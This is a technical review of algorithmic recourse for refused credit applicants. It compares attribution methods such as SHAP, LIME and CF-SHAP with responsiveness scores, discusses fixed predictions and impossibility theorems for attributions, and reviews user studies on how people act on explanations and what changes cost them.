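| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 6.8% | 56.5% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 21.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 24.0% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% | 30.6% |

Most of SHAP's 77.3% figure on HELOC is due to the model, because no single feature was enough to reverse the decision for 59.0% of people. Among the 41.0% for whom one feature was enough, SHAP listed such a feature for a little over half (22.7/41.0 = 55%). The action-aware version did so for 72%, and ordinary LIME for only 18%.

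SHAP failed on the German Credit dataset. With logistic regression, 74.2% of refused applicants could have gained approval by changing a single feature, but no SHAP list included such a feature. Applicants can change only 9 of the 36 features, so the top four were usually features like age or credit history. Removing the unchangeable features helped, but about two-thirds of the lists still contained no feature that could reverse the decision on its own, because some features that applicants can change have no effect on the decision.

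These results depend on which features count as changeable. On German Credit, Cheon and colleagues treat the size and length of the loan as fixed, although an applicant can usually ask for a smaller loan, which Budde and colleagues allowed. On HELOC, Cheon and colleagues hold an external risk estimate constant even when the person pays off debts, which would probably improve it. Both choices make the models look less responsive than they are. But the constraints also leave out people's individual limits, which would make decisions harder to reverse.

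Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only responsive features in every test, which the method guarantees by leaving out any feature with a score of 0. As a result, many people get no list. For logistic regression on HELOC, 59.0% of refused people would receive none, and a US lender would still have to give them reasons.

Even a responsive feature may be hard to use. In a version of Give Me Some Credit with continuous features, 48.1% of the SHAP lists included monthly income, which was responsive in 20.6% of those lists. Cheon and colleagues found that, with either SHAP or LIME, fewer than 7% of lists had at least one feature that was responsive, kept working once the person had passed some threshold, and worked in the direction most people would expect. No list had only features that met all three conditions.

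### Fixed predictions

A person has a fixed prediction if no permitted change, however many features it involves, reverses the decision. A model can produce fixed predictions simply by being accurate. Cheon and colleagues give an invented dataset with two features, in which these shares of borrowers repaid:

| | Savings below 60,000 | Savings of 60,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 years old | 10 of 50 | 30 of 40 |
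| 60 or older | 10 of 30 | 10 of 40 |

The most accurate model approves only people under 60 with high savings. It will refuse a 65-year-old with low savings no matter how much more they save.

SHAP nevertheless gives savings half of the attribution. If a refusal counts as 1 and all 160 people form the background, the average output is 120/160 = 0.75. Setting either age or savings to the person's value raises the average to 1, and setting the other then changes nothing, so each feature gets (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. With accepted people as the background, each gets 0.5, so CF-SHAP has the same problem. The action-aware version is arguably worse, since it removes age and leaves savings as the only reason.

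In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) point out that an audit of past applicants can miss fixed predictions, because a group with none in the data may still include a future applicant who would have one. They search instead for confined regions, ranges of feature values where everyone has a fixed prediction. For a linear classifier, their program finds the largest such region or proves that there isn't one, without any data about real applicants. They mention a British model for allocating donor livers that ruled out all young patients, no matter how ill they were.

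For other models, *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) extends responsiveness to changes in several features at once. The method draws random combinations of permitted changes and runs the model on each. If at least a share $\tau$ of all combinations would reverse the decision, the chance that $n$ draws all fail is at most $(1-\tau)^n$. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 draws for $\tau = 0.1$ and 299 for $\tau = 0.01$.

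They applied this to a model that predicts rearrest, using records of 29,400 people released in New York State. Of those predicted to be rearrested, 17.3% had fixed predictions, even if their criminal history could be cleared. To find the cause, they lifted the constraints one at a time. Responsiveness rose most when they let age at release or the drug-abuse label change, which suggests that the model relies on these more than on criminal history. "Fixed" has a weaker meaning here than in the lending study. The test shows only that fewer than 1% of combinations succeed, so a successful one could still exist.

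### Share of changes or cost of a change

Responsiveness and counterfactual-ability can rank the same features differently. One example is the loan applicant from the earlier sections, who earns £30,000 and uses 80% of their card limit. The table gives the lowest L1 cost of getting approved through each feature, and two versions of the responsiveness score. In the first version, income and utilisation can move either way, while in the second, income can only rise and utilisation can only fall. Account age can only rise in both.

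| Feature | Lowest cost | Responsiveness, either direction | Responsiveness, improvements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Card utilisation | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Account age | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Reversing the decision takes less effort through income than through utilisation. But if we count changes in both directions, utilisation is more responsive, because the model would approve the applicant at any utilisation up to 50%, which is half of the utilisation range, and at any income from £42,000 to £65,000, which is 46% of the income range. If we exclude changes for the worse, income is more responsive.

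The score also depends on the permitted range. If only raises are allowed, increasing the maximum income from £65,000 to £115,000 increases the score for income from 0.66 to 0.86, although the applicant still needs a raise of exactly £12,000. In the continuous version of Give Me Some Credit, the permitted range for monthly income extends to 3,008,750. A raise drawn uniformly from that range is nearly always enormous, so the score depends mostly on whether the model would approve someone with an extremely high income.

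So the responsiveness score isn't a good measure of how hard it is to get approved, but it doesn't require a cost function or an assumption about how people divide their effort. Counterfactual-ability requires both, but it can measure how hard a change to several features would be.

For the lender that requires both an income of £40,000 and a utilisation of at most 50%, a list of exactly these two features is ideal. Acting on it takes an effort of 0.50 under free choice, and 45% of random combinations of improvements to both features succeed. But neither change works alone, so both features have a responsiveness score of 0, and the lending study would count the list among those with nothing responsive. On HELOC with logistic regression, 36.8% of refused people need a joint change of some kind, so the 77.3% figure overstates how many SHAP lists were useless, though the study doesn't show by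 how much.

Joint changes can also fail when the person can make only some of them. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) re-scores recourse methods after undoing every recommended change that the person can't make. If a recommendation involves only two or three features and one of them can't be changed, the remaining changes rarely reverse the decision.

Cheon and colleagues suggest a version of their score that accounts for cost by adding up the costs of all the successful changes to a feature. They mean to highlight the features that are easiest to change, but an unresponsive feature has no successful changes, so the formula as printed gives it a total of 0 and makes it look like the easiest of all. Taking the lowest cost among the successful changes would be better. This is the same as counterfactual-ability for a list of one feature, with constraints and free choice.

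An analyst can use the two measures together. Before comparing any costs, they should report what share of refused people have fixed predictions, what share have a listed feature that works alone, and what share have listed features that work only in combination. In the example with 1,000 applicants, an analyst who reported these figures would have seen that 900 got nothing from either method.

### Why similar people can need opposite advice

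Better attribution methods can't remove every failure. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

They treat an attribution $\varphi(x)$ as an arrow in the space of features. (For Shapley values, this means multiplying each one by the direction of the helpful move first.) A person can travel at most a distance $\delta$, their reach. The method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever an approved point lies within reach, the arrow points towards one:

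$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some approved } y \text{ with } \lVert y - x \rVert \le \delta.$$

The length of the arrow doesn't matter. If no change within the person's reach would lead to approval, any arrow satisfies the first property. The second property is *continuity*, which means that a tiny difference between two people can't cause a jump in their explanations.

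One feature is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a lender has one loan scheme for small firms and another for large ones, and refuses firms in between. Let $x$ be a firm's size on a scale where the lender approves the firm if $|x| \ge 1$, and let the reach be 1.

- A refused firm with $0 < x < 1$ can get to 1, since the distance $1 - x$ is less than 1. It can't get to −1, because $x + 1$ is more than 1. The arrow has to point right, so $\varphi(x) > 0$.
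- For a refused firm with $-1 < x < 0$, the opposite holds, so $\varphi(x) < 0$.
- If $\varphi$ is continuous, it can't jump from negative to positive values, so $\varphi(0) = 0$.
- But a firm at 0 can get to either 1 or −1, both at a distance of exactly 1. Recourse exists, so the arrow has to point somewhere, and $\varphi(0)$ can't be 0.

This is a contradiction, so no attribution can be both continuous and recourse sensitive for this lender.

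The conflict arises when the reach is at least 1 but less than 2. With a reach below 1, firms near the middle cannot get approved, so the arrow can shrink to zero there without breaking the rule. With a reach of 2 or more, every refused firm can get to 1, so an arrow that always points right works for all of them.

The general theorem covers any positive reach and any number of features. It requires that the person's satisfaction depend only on the model's output before and after the change, that some change in that output would satisfy them but an unchanged output would not, and that they can move along a straight line longer than their reach. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. But if the approved region is convex (the straight line between any two approved points stays inside it), an arrow to the nearest approved point has both.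 The approved region is convex for our original lender's linear model and for the lender that requires both a high income and a low utilisation.

The nearest approved point jumps only where two approved points are equally close. Few people will be exactly there, but Fokkema and colleagues reply that many may be close to such a place, where a small change in a person's data could reverse the advice. They still think recourse should take priority over continuity, which seems right for a refused applicant. CF-SHAP's direction signs already give up continuity, because they jump from −1 to +1.

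### When an attribution is no better than a guess

In that proof, the problem arises only for firms near the middle. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that can apply to every person, for attributions that are *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the attributions add up to the model's output for the person minus its average output on the background data. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference point to the person.

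A user knows the person's features, the background data and the attribution, but not the model. They want to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases within some window around the person's value. Let Spec be the user's chance of being right in the worst case among models that rise, and Sens the same chance among models that fall. Then, under the theorem's conditions,

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1.$$

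A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to score higher.

The proof shows that for any behaviour inside the window and any number, some model has exactly that behaviour and exactly that attribution. We can see this with card utilisation as the only feature. Let the background be one accepted person at 20% with an output of −0.20, and let the applicant be at 80% with an output of 0.12. Completeness fixes the attribution at 0.12 − (−0.20) = 0.32, whatever the model does elsewhere. Here are two possible models:

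- In model A, the output rises in a straight line between the two people. The applicant gets approved by cutting utilisation to 57.5%.
- In model B, the output climbs to 0.32 at a utilisation of 70% and then falls by 0.02 per point. The applicant gets approved by *raising* utilisation to 86%. If they cut it instead, they have to get down to about 39%.

The attribution is 0.32 in both cases. CF-SHAP's direction sign is also the same, because the accepted person has lower utilisation than the applicant. Under model B, an applicant who follows the sign cuts utilisation by 41 points when raising it by 6 would have been enough.

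The theorem requires that some of the background data lie outside the window, as it does here, and that the user can't rule out models that take any shape inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions, but linear models can't. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost don't meet the second condition as written, because their outputs change in steps.

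The theorem also keeps the background fixed while the model varies. Albini and colleagues note that CF-SHAP inherits the usual properties of SHAP, including completeness, but it chooses its background by checking whom the model accepts. This gives its user some information that the theorem's user lacks, though the example shows that this information may not be enough.

Because the theorem is about the worst case, SHAP could still do well on the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. One is a calculation for the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the person at $x = 1$. They conclude that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the model's slope for at least a quarter of these models. This conclusion seems to need a condition that the paper leaves out. It holds if the background has a mean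 of 0, but if $n = 2$ and everyone in the background is at 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

The other is an experiment on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test examples. They recorded whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range increased the output more than lowering it did, and tried to predict this from whether the attribution exceeded a threshold. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the example, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

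This experiment is weaker evidence against attributions with direction signs than it looks. It treats a large positive attribution as evidence that increasing the feature raises the output. But income and utilisation both have positive attributions for our loan applicant, and increasing them moves the risk score in opposite directions. In a linear model, the user can work out the direction by also checking whether the person's value for the feature is above or below the background mean, which the experiment didn't test. It also had no approval threshold, so it doesn't show how often someone who acts on an attribution would be approved.

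### What the theorems leave possible

One solution, which Fokkema and colleagues suggest, is to give people a set of directions instead of just one. If the firms in the example have a reach of 1.5, those between −0.5 and 0.5 would learn that they can either shrink or grow, and the other refused firms would learn which of the two is open to them. The set still changes at −0.5 and 0.5, but only by gaining or losing an option, so two neighbouring firms never get completely opposite advice. The drawback is that the explanation is longer.

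They also suggest describing the change using a more abstract feature. The lender approves firms with $x^2 \ge 1$, so the same advice, "increase $x^2$", is correct for every refused firm. A firm's owner would need it in plainer words, such as "get further from the middle, in either direction".

Restricting the model also helps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions that the person's own prediction leaves possible. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, which extends the negative result to a type of model that Bilodeau and colleagues' condition excludes. It becomes informative if the user knows the tree is shallow enough. Similarly, counterfactuals become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast the model's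 output can change. Without such a limit, the model might approve one profile and refuse all those right next to it. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by publishing such facts about its model. But an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all, which may be far too little to help an applicant get a loan.

The most direct solution is to run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs can settle whether a feature affects the output, if the output can't change faster than a known rate. For example, if a model's output changes by at most 1 per unit of input and we want to detect an effect of 0.01 when a feature moves by up to 0.05, their formula gives five random runs at least a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% chance of detecting it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, and for ten features they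 estimate about 20,000.

Responsiveness scores and the search behind counterfactual-ability both work by running the model, so neither theorem prevents a lender from checking its own lists. Before sending a letter, the lender can try the permitted changes to each listed feature, and then joint changes if changing one feature alone doesn't reverse the decision. Alongside the required reasons, it can then tell the applicant which features to change, in which direction and by how much. The applicant cannot run the model and has to rely on the letter for this information.

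## Testing the assumed person against real people

Running the model shows whether a change would get an applicant approved, but not whether the applicant would choose that change after reading the letter, or how hard they would find it. Those answers come from the action rule and the cost function, which are both claims about people. Albini and colleagues say they don't claim to predict what people do with explanations, so their results hold only as far as the assumed person resembles real people.

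To test the action rule, researchers would record which features people change, and by how much, after reading an attribution. To test the cost function, they would measure the time and money those changes take, or at least ask people to choose between changes that would both get them approved. Asking people which explanation they like best tests neither the action rule nor the cost function.

There is little evidence of either kind. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, cite a survey of over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, which found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users. Their own experiments come closest to testing the action rule.

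### What people did with a list of reasons

Participants played a college career counsellor who helps rejected students reapply for internships. Each CV rated four skills from zero to five stars. A hidden logistic regression decided who got in, using weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the skills. Participants read an explanation of the rejection and chose up to four courses, each worth one star. The student was struggling to pay rent, so they needed to get in quickly.

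The model and the explanations did not account for the course timetable. Following the explanation took two semesters in "aligned" tasks and three in "misaligned" tasks, where a different set of courses would have worked in two.

Three experiments, with about 100 participants each, compared a ranked list of three skills with another explanation. Every participant used both.

| Alternative to the list | Accepted, list | Accepted, alternative | Semesters if misaligned, list | Semesters if misaligned, alternative | Preferred the alternative |
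|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 77.2% | 78.5% | 2.47 | 2.90 | 74% |
| Attribution bars | 79.2% | 81.0% | 2.52 | 2.62 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 72.3% | 88.1% | 2.36 | 2.95 | 75% |

About three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative each time, but in misaligned tasks it always led to slower plans. Only the pair of counterfactuals clearly raised the acceptance rate. The semester figures cover only accepted applications, which took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about 90% took three.

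The participants' bonus combines speed and success, paying five cents for a successful two-semester plan and one cent for a three-semester plan. If acceptance in misaligned tasks was about 78% with either explanation, participants earned roughly 2.4 cents per task with the list and 1.1 cents with the single counterfactual. In aligned tasks, they earned slightly more with the counterfactual, about 3.9 cents compared with 3.7.

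Most participants followed the counterfactual closely even when it was slow, though this may not carry over to other tasks. Upadhyay and colleagues mention a study by Lee and Chew in which clinicians and laypeople relied less on wrong AI assessments when shown counterfactuals than when shown feature-based explanations.

The participants' descriptions of their choices are more useful for judging the action rule. In aligned tasks, most people who saw the ranked list gave the top skill the most courses and split the rest equally between the second and third. With four courses, that is two, one and one. Dividing four courses in proportion to the top three weights gives 2.0, 1.25 and 0.75, which rounds to the same plan. So people favoured the first entry even though the list had no numbers, whereas the random action rule ignores the order.

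When the timetable made a skill slow to improve, many participants put less into it or skipped it. A model in which people choose freely from the list, with costs that include their circumstances, describes this better than a half-line does. The bars had the opposite effect on some people. One participant took two astronomy courses because its bar was almost twice as long as the others. Such reasoning probably explains why the bars led to slower plans than the list.

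None of this tests CF-SHAP against ordinary SHAP. The bars showed the model's weights, which were the same for every student, and increasing a feature always helped. Even in this easy setting, about a fifth of the plans failed. The half-line rules assume that people keep going until they succeed, but these participants had one attempt per task and were advising a fictional student.

### Whether a shorter distance makes people more willing

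*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) tests the cost function more directly. The researchers recruited 362 people who were interested in a car loan and asked for their real profile details. Everyone applied for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. A hidden rule rejected any loan above a quarter of income, so all the applications failed. Participants then rated suggested changes at different distances from their own profile, measured by the number of features changed and by L1 distance.

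Participants' acceptance of a suggestion didn't correlate with its distance. They were most willing to act on a suggestion at the shortest distance, and their willingness was roughly constant beyond that.

This is evidence against distance as a measure of effort, but it isn't conclusive, because willingness also depends on whether a suggestion seems sensible and how much the person wants the car. We would also see a flat response if any substantial change took a large fixed effort and the size of the change hardly mattered. In that case, many of the small reductions in distance that count as wins for an attribution method would not matter to applicants.

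Other studies have used substitutes for the affected person. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators acted as 100 synthetic users with assigned preferences. They judged 60% of the new method's recommendations reasonable, compared with 33% for the strongest baseline. This shows that the recommendations suited the assigned preferences, but not that real people have such preferences.

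*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines whether multimodal language models can stand in for study participants. Its recourse task uses 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants and correlates L1 distance with willingness to follow the plan. Even a model that reproduced people's ratings perfectly couldn't show how burdensome the plans are, because the ratings measure willingness.

### Asking people what a change costs them

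The simplest approach is to ask people which features they can change and within what range. Koh, Kim and Jo (2024), in *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization*, compared this with asking them to weight each feature by difficulty. Thirty participants played rejected LendingClub applicants and could request new proposals up to five times. Depending on the condition, they could set limits on each feature, weights, both, or neither.

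Participants found a proposal they considered useful in 55 of 60 tasks with limits, 54 with weights and 57 with both. These differences are too small to favour any option. But participants found limits less frustrating and weights more mentally demanding, and 23 of the 30 questioned what the weights did. One gave features a weight of 10, but the system still changed them. When limits were also available, people used weights less often and chose smaller weights. An analyst who can ask only one question should probably ask about limits.

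Limits don't show which of two possible changes is harder. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a method by Rawal and Lakkaraju that learns this from pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{feature } i \text{ seems harder to change than } j) = \frac{\beta_i}{\beta_i + \beta_j}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of feature $i$. For our loan applicant's two lists, the break-even weight on utilisation was 0.8, so income has to be 1.25 times as hard to change as utilisation before the population list becomes better. Under this model, the ratio reaches 1.25 when 55.6% of people say income is harder. With 100 answers, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so we could hardly distinguish that result from an even split.

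A deeper problem with using $\beta$ as a cost is that the model treats agreement as a large difference. If everyone agrees that income is slightly harder to change, the estimated ratio becomes infinite. Asking about specific amounts, such as £5,000 more income or 15 points less utilisation, partly avoids this problem. There can also be too many comparisons to ask about, since 23 features make 253 pairs.

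Budde and colleagues use rankings instead:

1. The person sorts the features into those they can change and those they can't.
2. They rank the first group from easiest to hardest, or give each feature a difficulty score.
3. A formula turns each rank into a weight.
4. A program searches for the easiest successful change under those weights, using only the features in the first group.

For a feature with rank $s$ out of $S$, the weight is

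$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\left(\frac{s-1}{S-1}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weights rise. Suppose the loan applicant ranks utilisation as easiest to change, then income, then account age. With weights from 1 to 7 and $\alpha = 1$, income gets a weight of 4. The £12,000 raise has a difficulty score of 0.96 and the 30-point cut in utilisation has a score of 0.30, so the population list is better. With weights from 1 to 1.4, income gets a weight of 1.2 and the raise scores 0.288, so the CF-SHAP list is better. The applicant's ranking is the same in both cases, so the result depends on the range the analyst chose.

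Budde and colleagues measured the benefit of ranking-based weights on simulated loan applicants. With equal weights, their fast method recommended changing a person's least-preferred feature in 85.2% of cases. With weights from rankings and $\alpha = 1$, this fell to 2.9%, but the share of realistic profiles also fell, from 88.6% to 53.2%. With their slower method, which accepts only realistic profiles, recommendations to change the least-preferred feature fell less, from 61.4% to 44.3%. The researchers drew the rankings at random, so these figures measure how well the program follows a ranking, not whether the ranking reflects how hard each change would be for a real person.

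Another option is to choose each question in light of the previous answers. De Toni, Teso and Lepri (2024), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, start with an uncertain estimate of a person's costs and offer a small set of options. The person's choice updates the estimate, and the program picks the next set by how much information the answer is expected to add. They report better success rates and lower costs than non-personalised methods after a handful of questions. The 2022 version acknowledges that the field still lacked tests with real users, which it says are difficult because participants would have to feel unfairly treated by a decision that affects their own lives.

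In *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) compared guided questions with free exploration of alternatives in a fictional lending task. People felt less free to try what-if scenarios with the guided questions, but free exploration seemed less efficient to them the longer they spent on it.

*HARE*, a paper on recourse with a human in the loop, points out that two people with identical features may prefer very different changes. Combining many people's answers into one set of weights therefore wouldn't replace asking the individual.

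A lender with repeat customers can also look at what has changed in their records. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, compare a proposed change with the $s$ most similar changes in such records:

$$L(x, x') = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \lVert (x' - x) - D_{(i)} \rVert,$$

where $D_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest change that someone actually went through. With records one year apart, making an account twelve years older would be far from every observed change, a problem that quantile shift misses. But the formula compares only changes, not starting points. If £12,000 raises are common among high earners, one would look realistic for our applicant too. Asemota and Hooker also caution that the records don't show whether people made the changes on purpose.

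### Personal limits and misleading averages

In Budde and colleagues' tests, personal limits cut the success rate from 96% to 22% but seemed to have little effect on cost. With the slower method, the average cost was 0.057 when people could change all four features, 0.070 with three, 0.078 with two and 0.077 with one.

These averages leave out everyone without a solution. On Give Me Some Credit, where only the fast method was used, the average cost fell from 0.579 to 0.549 when people had fewer features they could change, while the success rate fell from 88% to 75%. Removing options can't make a person's easiest successful change any easier. Most likely, the people who needed the most demanding changes dropped out of the average, though the fast method could also have contributed because it doesn't always find the easiest change.

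People in different groups can also face different limits on what they can change. In one simulation, Budde and colleagues gave applicants a random race label unrelated to their other features or to the decision, then made the features that applicants could change depend on race. Gaps appeared between the groups in how much effort the changes required and how realistic they were. An analyst who assigned everyone the same limits would have missed these gaps.

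### A small validation study

A lender or researcher could test the score with sliders and a copy of the model.

1. Choose refused applicants for whom two attribution methods produce different lists and the score predicts a clear winner. Present both lists in the format of a real letter, with the same direction signs. Add a third list in random order as a baseline.
2. Recruit people who have recently applied for credit, and use their own details if possible. Otherwise, give each participant a profile with a monthly budget, a deadline and a circumstance the model doesn't know about, such as childcare that rules out extra shifts.
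3. Before showing any list, ask what the participant could change and by how much. Then have them choose between pairs of specific changes.
4. Show one list at random. Record which features they change, in which direction and by how much. Analyse the first attempt separately, then tell them the decision and let them try again a fixed number of times.
5. At the end, ask which list they prefer, and report this separately from the results.

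The recorded amounts test the action rule. Suppose a participant with our loan applicant's profile sees the top two CF-SHAP entries and chooses £8,000 more income and 10 points less utilisation. These are shifts of 16 and 10 percentiles, so 62% of the effort goes to income. The proportional rule predicts 71% and the equal-effort rule predicts 50%, so the proportional rule is slightly closer, but one participant isn't enough to decide between them. The plan lowers the risk score by exactly the required 0.12, with an L1 distance of 0.26.

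The choices in step 3 test the cost function. If its ranking matches people's judgment of which change is easier in only about half of those choices, it does no better than chance.

To test the ranking of the methods, the analyst can pair participants who had the same profile but different lists, score the difficulty of both plans using the average of the pair's stated weights, and treat a plan that never succeeds as infinitely difficult. The list that led to the easier plan wins the pair, and a list's lead is the share of pairs it wins minus the share it loses. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $W$ at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs at most about $(2.8/W)^2$ pairs.

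With four listed features, CF-SHAP's published leads are 5.1 points on HELOC and 9.8 on Lending Club. Detecting leads of that size would take about 3,000 and 820 pairs, respectively. Step 1 therefore selects profiles with a clear predicted winner. If the true lead on those profiles is 30 points, 87 pairs are enough. The result would show whether the score's stronger predictions are correct, but it wouldn't estimate the average lead among all applicants.

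If the predicted winner loses, the analyst should recalculate the costs of the same plans with the original cost function. If this restores the predicted ranking, the cost function is probably wrong, since people responded to the lists roughly as assumed. If it doesn't, the action rule is more likely to be wrong. The predicted winner may also win even though people divide their effort quite differently from the rule. The score would then be usable for ranking methods, although its costs would be wrong.

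### Varying the assumed person

Anyone who can't run a study can at least test how much the result depends on the person they assumed. The 2022 robustness checks all assumed that moving a feature by one percentile is equally hard for every feature.

In the table, we vary both this assumption and the action rule for our loan applicant, with two listed features and L1 costs. We based the second row on how Upadhyay and colleagues' participants favoured the first entry.

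| How the person uses the list | CF-SHAP, equal difficulty | Population, equal difficulty | CF-SHAP, income twice as hard | Population, income twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry only | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.480 | 0.300 |
| Two parts to the first, one to the second | 0.257 | 0.277 | 0.429 | 0.369 |
| In proportion to the attributions | 0.255 | 0.269 | 0.436 | 0.392 |
| Free choice | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

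How difficult it is to change income determines which list does better, and the action rule affects only the size of the gap. In the first three rows, the lists are equal at the break-even ratio of 1.25, where every combination of the two changes that just gets the applicant approved has a total difficulty of 0.30. With more features or a non-linear model, the action rule could also affect which list does better.

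We don't know the true ratio, but we can draw it from a plausible range. Suppose its logarithm is normally distributed across applicants, with a median ratio of 1 and 95% of ratios between one-third and 3. The CF-SHAP list is then better for about 65% of applicants. If the median is 1.5 instead, with the same relative spread, the list is better for only 37%. For a whole dataset, the analyst can draw one set of weights and limits per person, use it for every method, and repeat the comparison with each action rule. The least favourable results are worth reporting alongside the average, as are the results for each group whose limits might differ.

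People also carry out plans imprecisely. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* by adding random noise to counterfactuals and checking whether they still work. The same test matters here because the score stops at the first approved point, where any shortfall means another refusal. Suppose the changes our applicant achieves vary around their target with a standard deviation of 5 percentiles for income and 1 for utilisation. To have a 95% chance of approval, they need to aim to raise their income by 32.2 percentiles or cut their utilisation by 31.6. This makes the population list slightly better, even with equal weights.

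Finally, *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) considers the possibility that people stop partway. Suppose the applicant gets the population list with one entry, makes half of the required cut in utilisation and reapplies. Utilisation is now 65% and its attribution falls to 0.06, so the second letter lists income instead, at 0.10. The applicant then needs another £6,000 a year, which brings the total cost to 0.27 rather than 0.30. With the CF-SHAP list, the applicant would first get half of the raise. If the comparison group stayed the same, income and utilisation would then tie at 0.04, and the total cost would be 0.24 or 0.27, depending on which the second letter listed.
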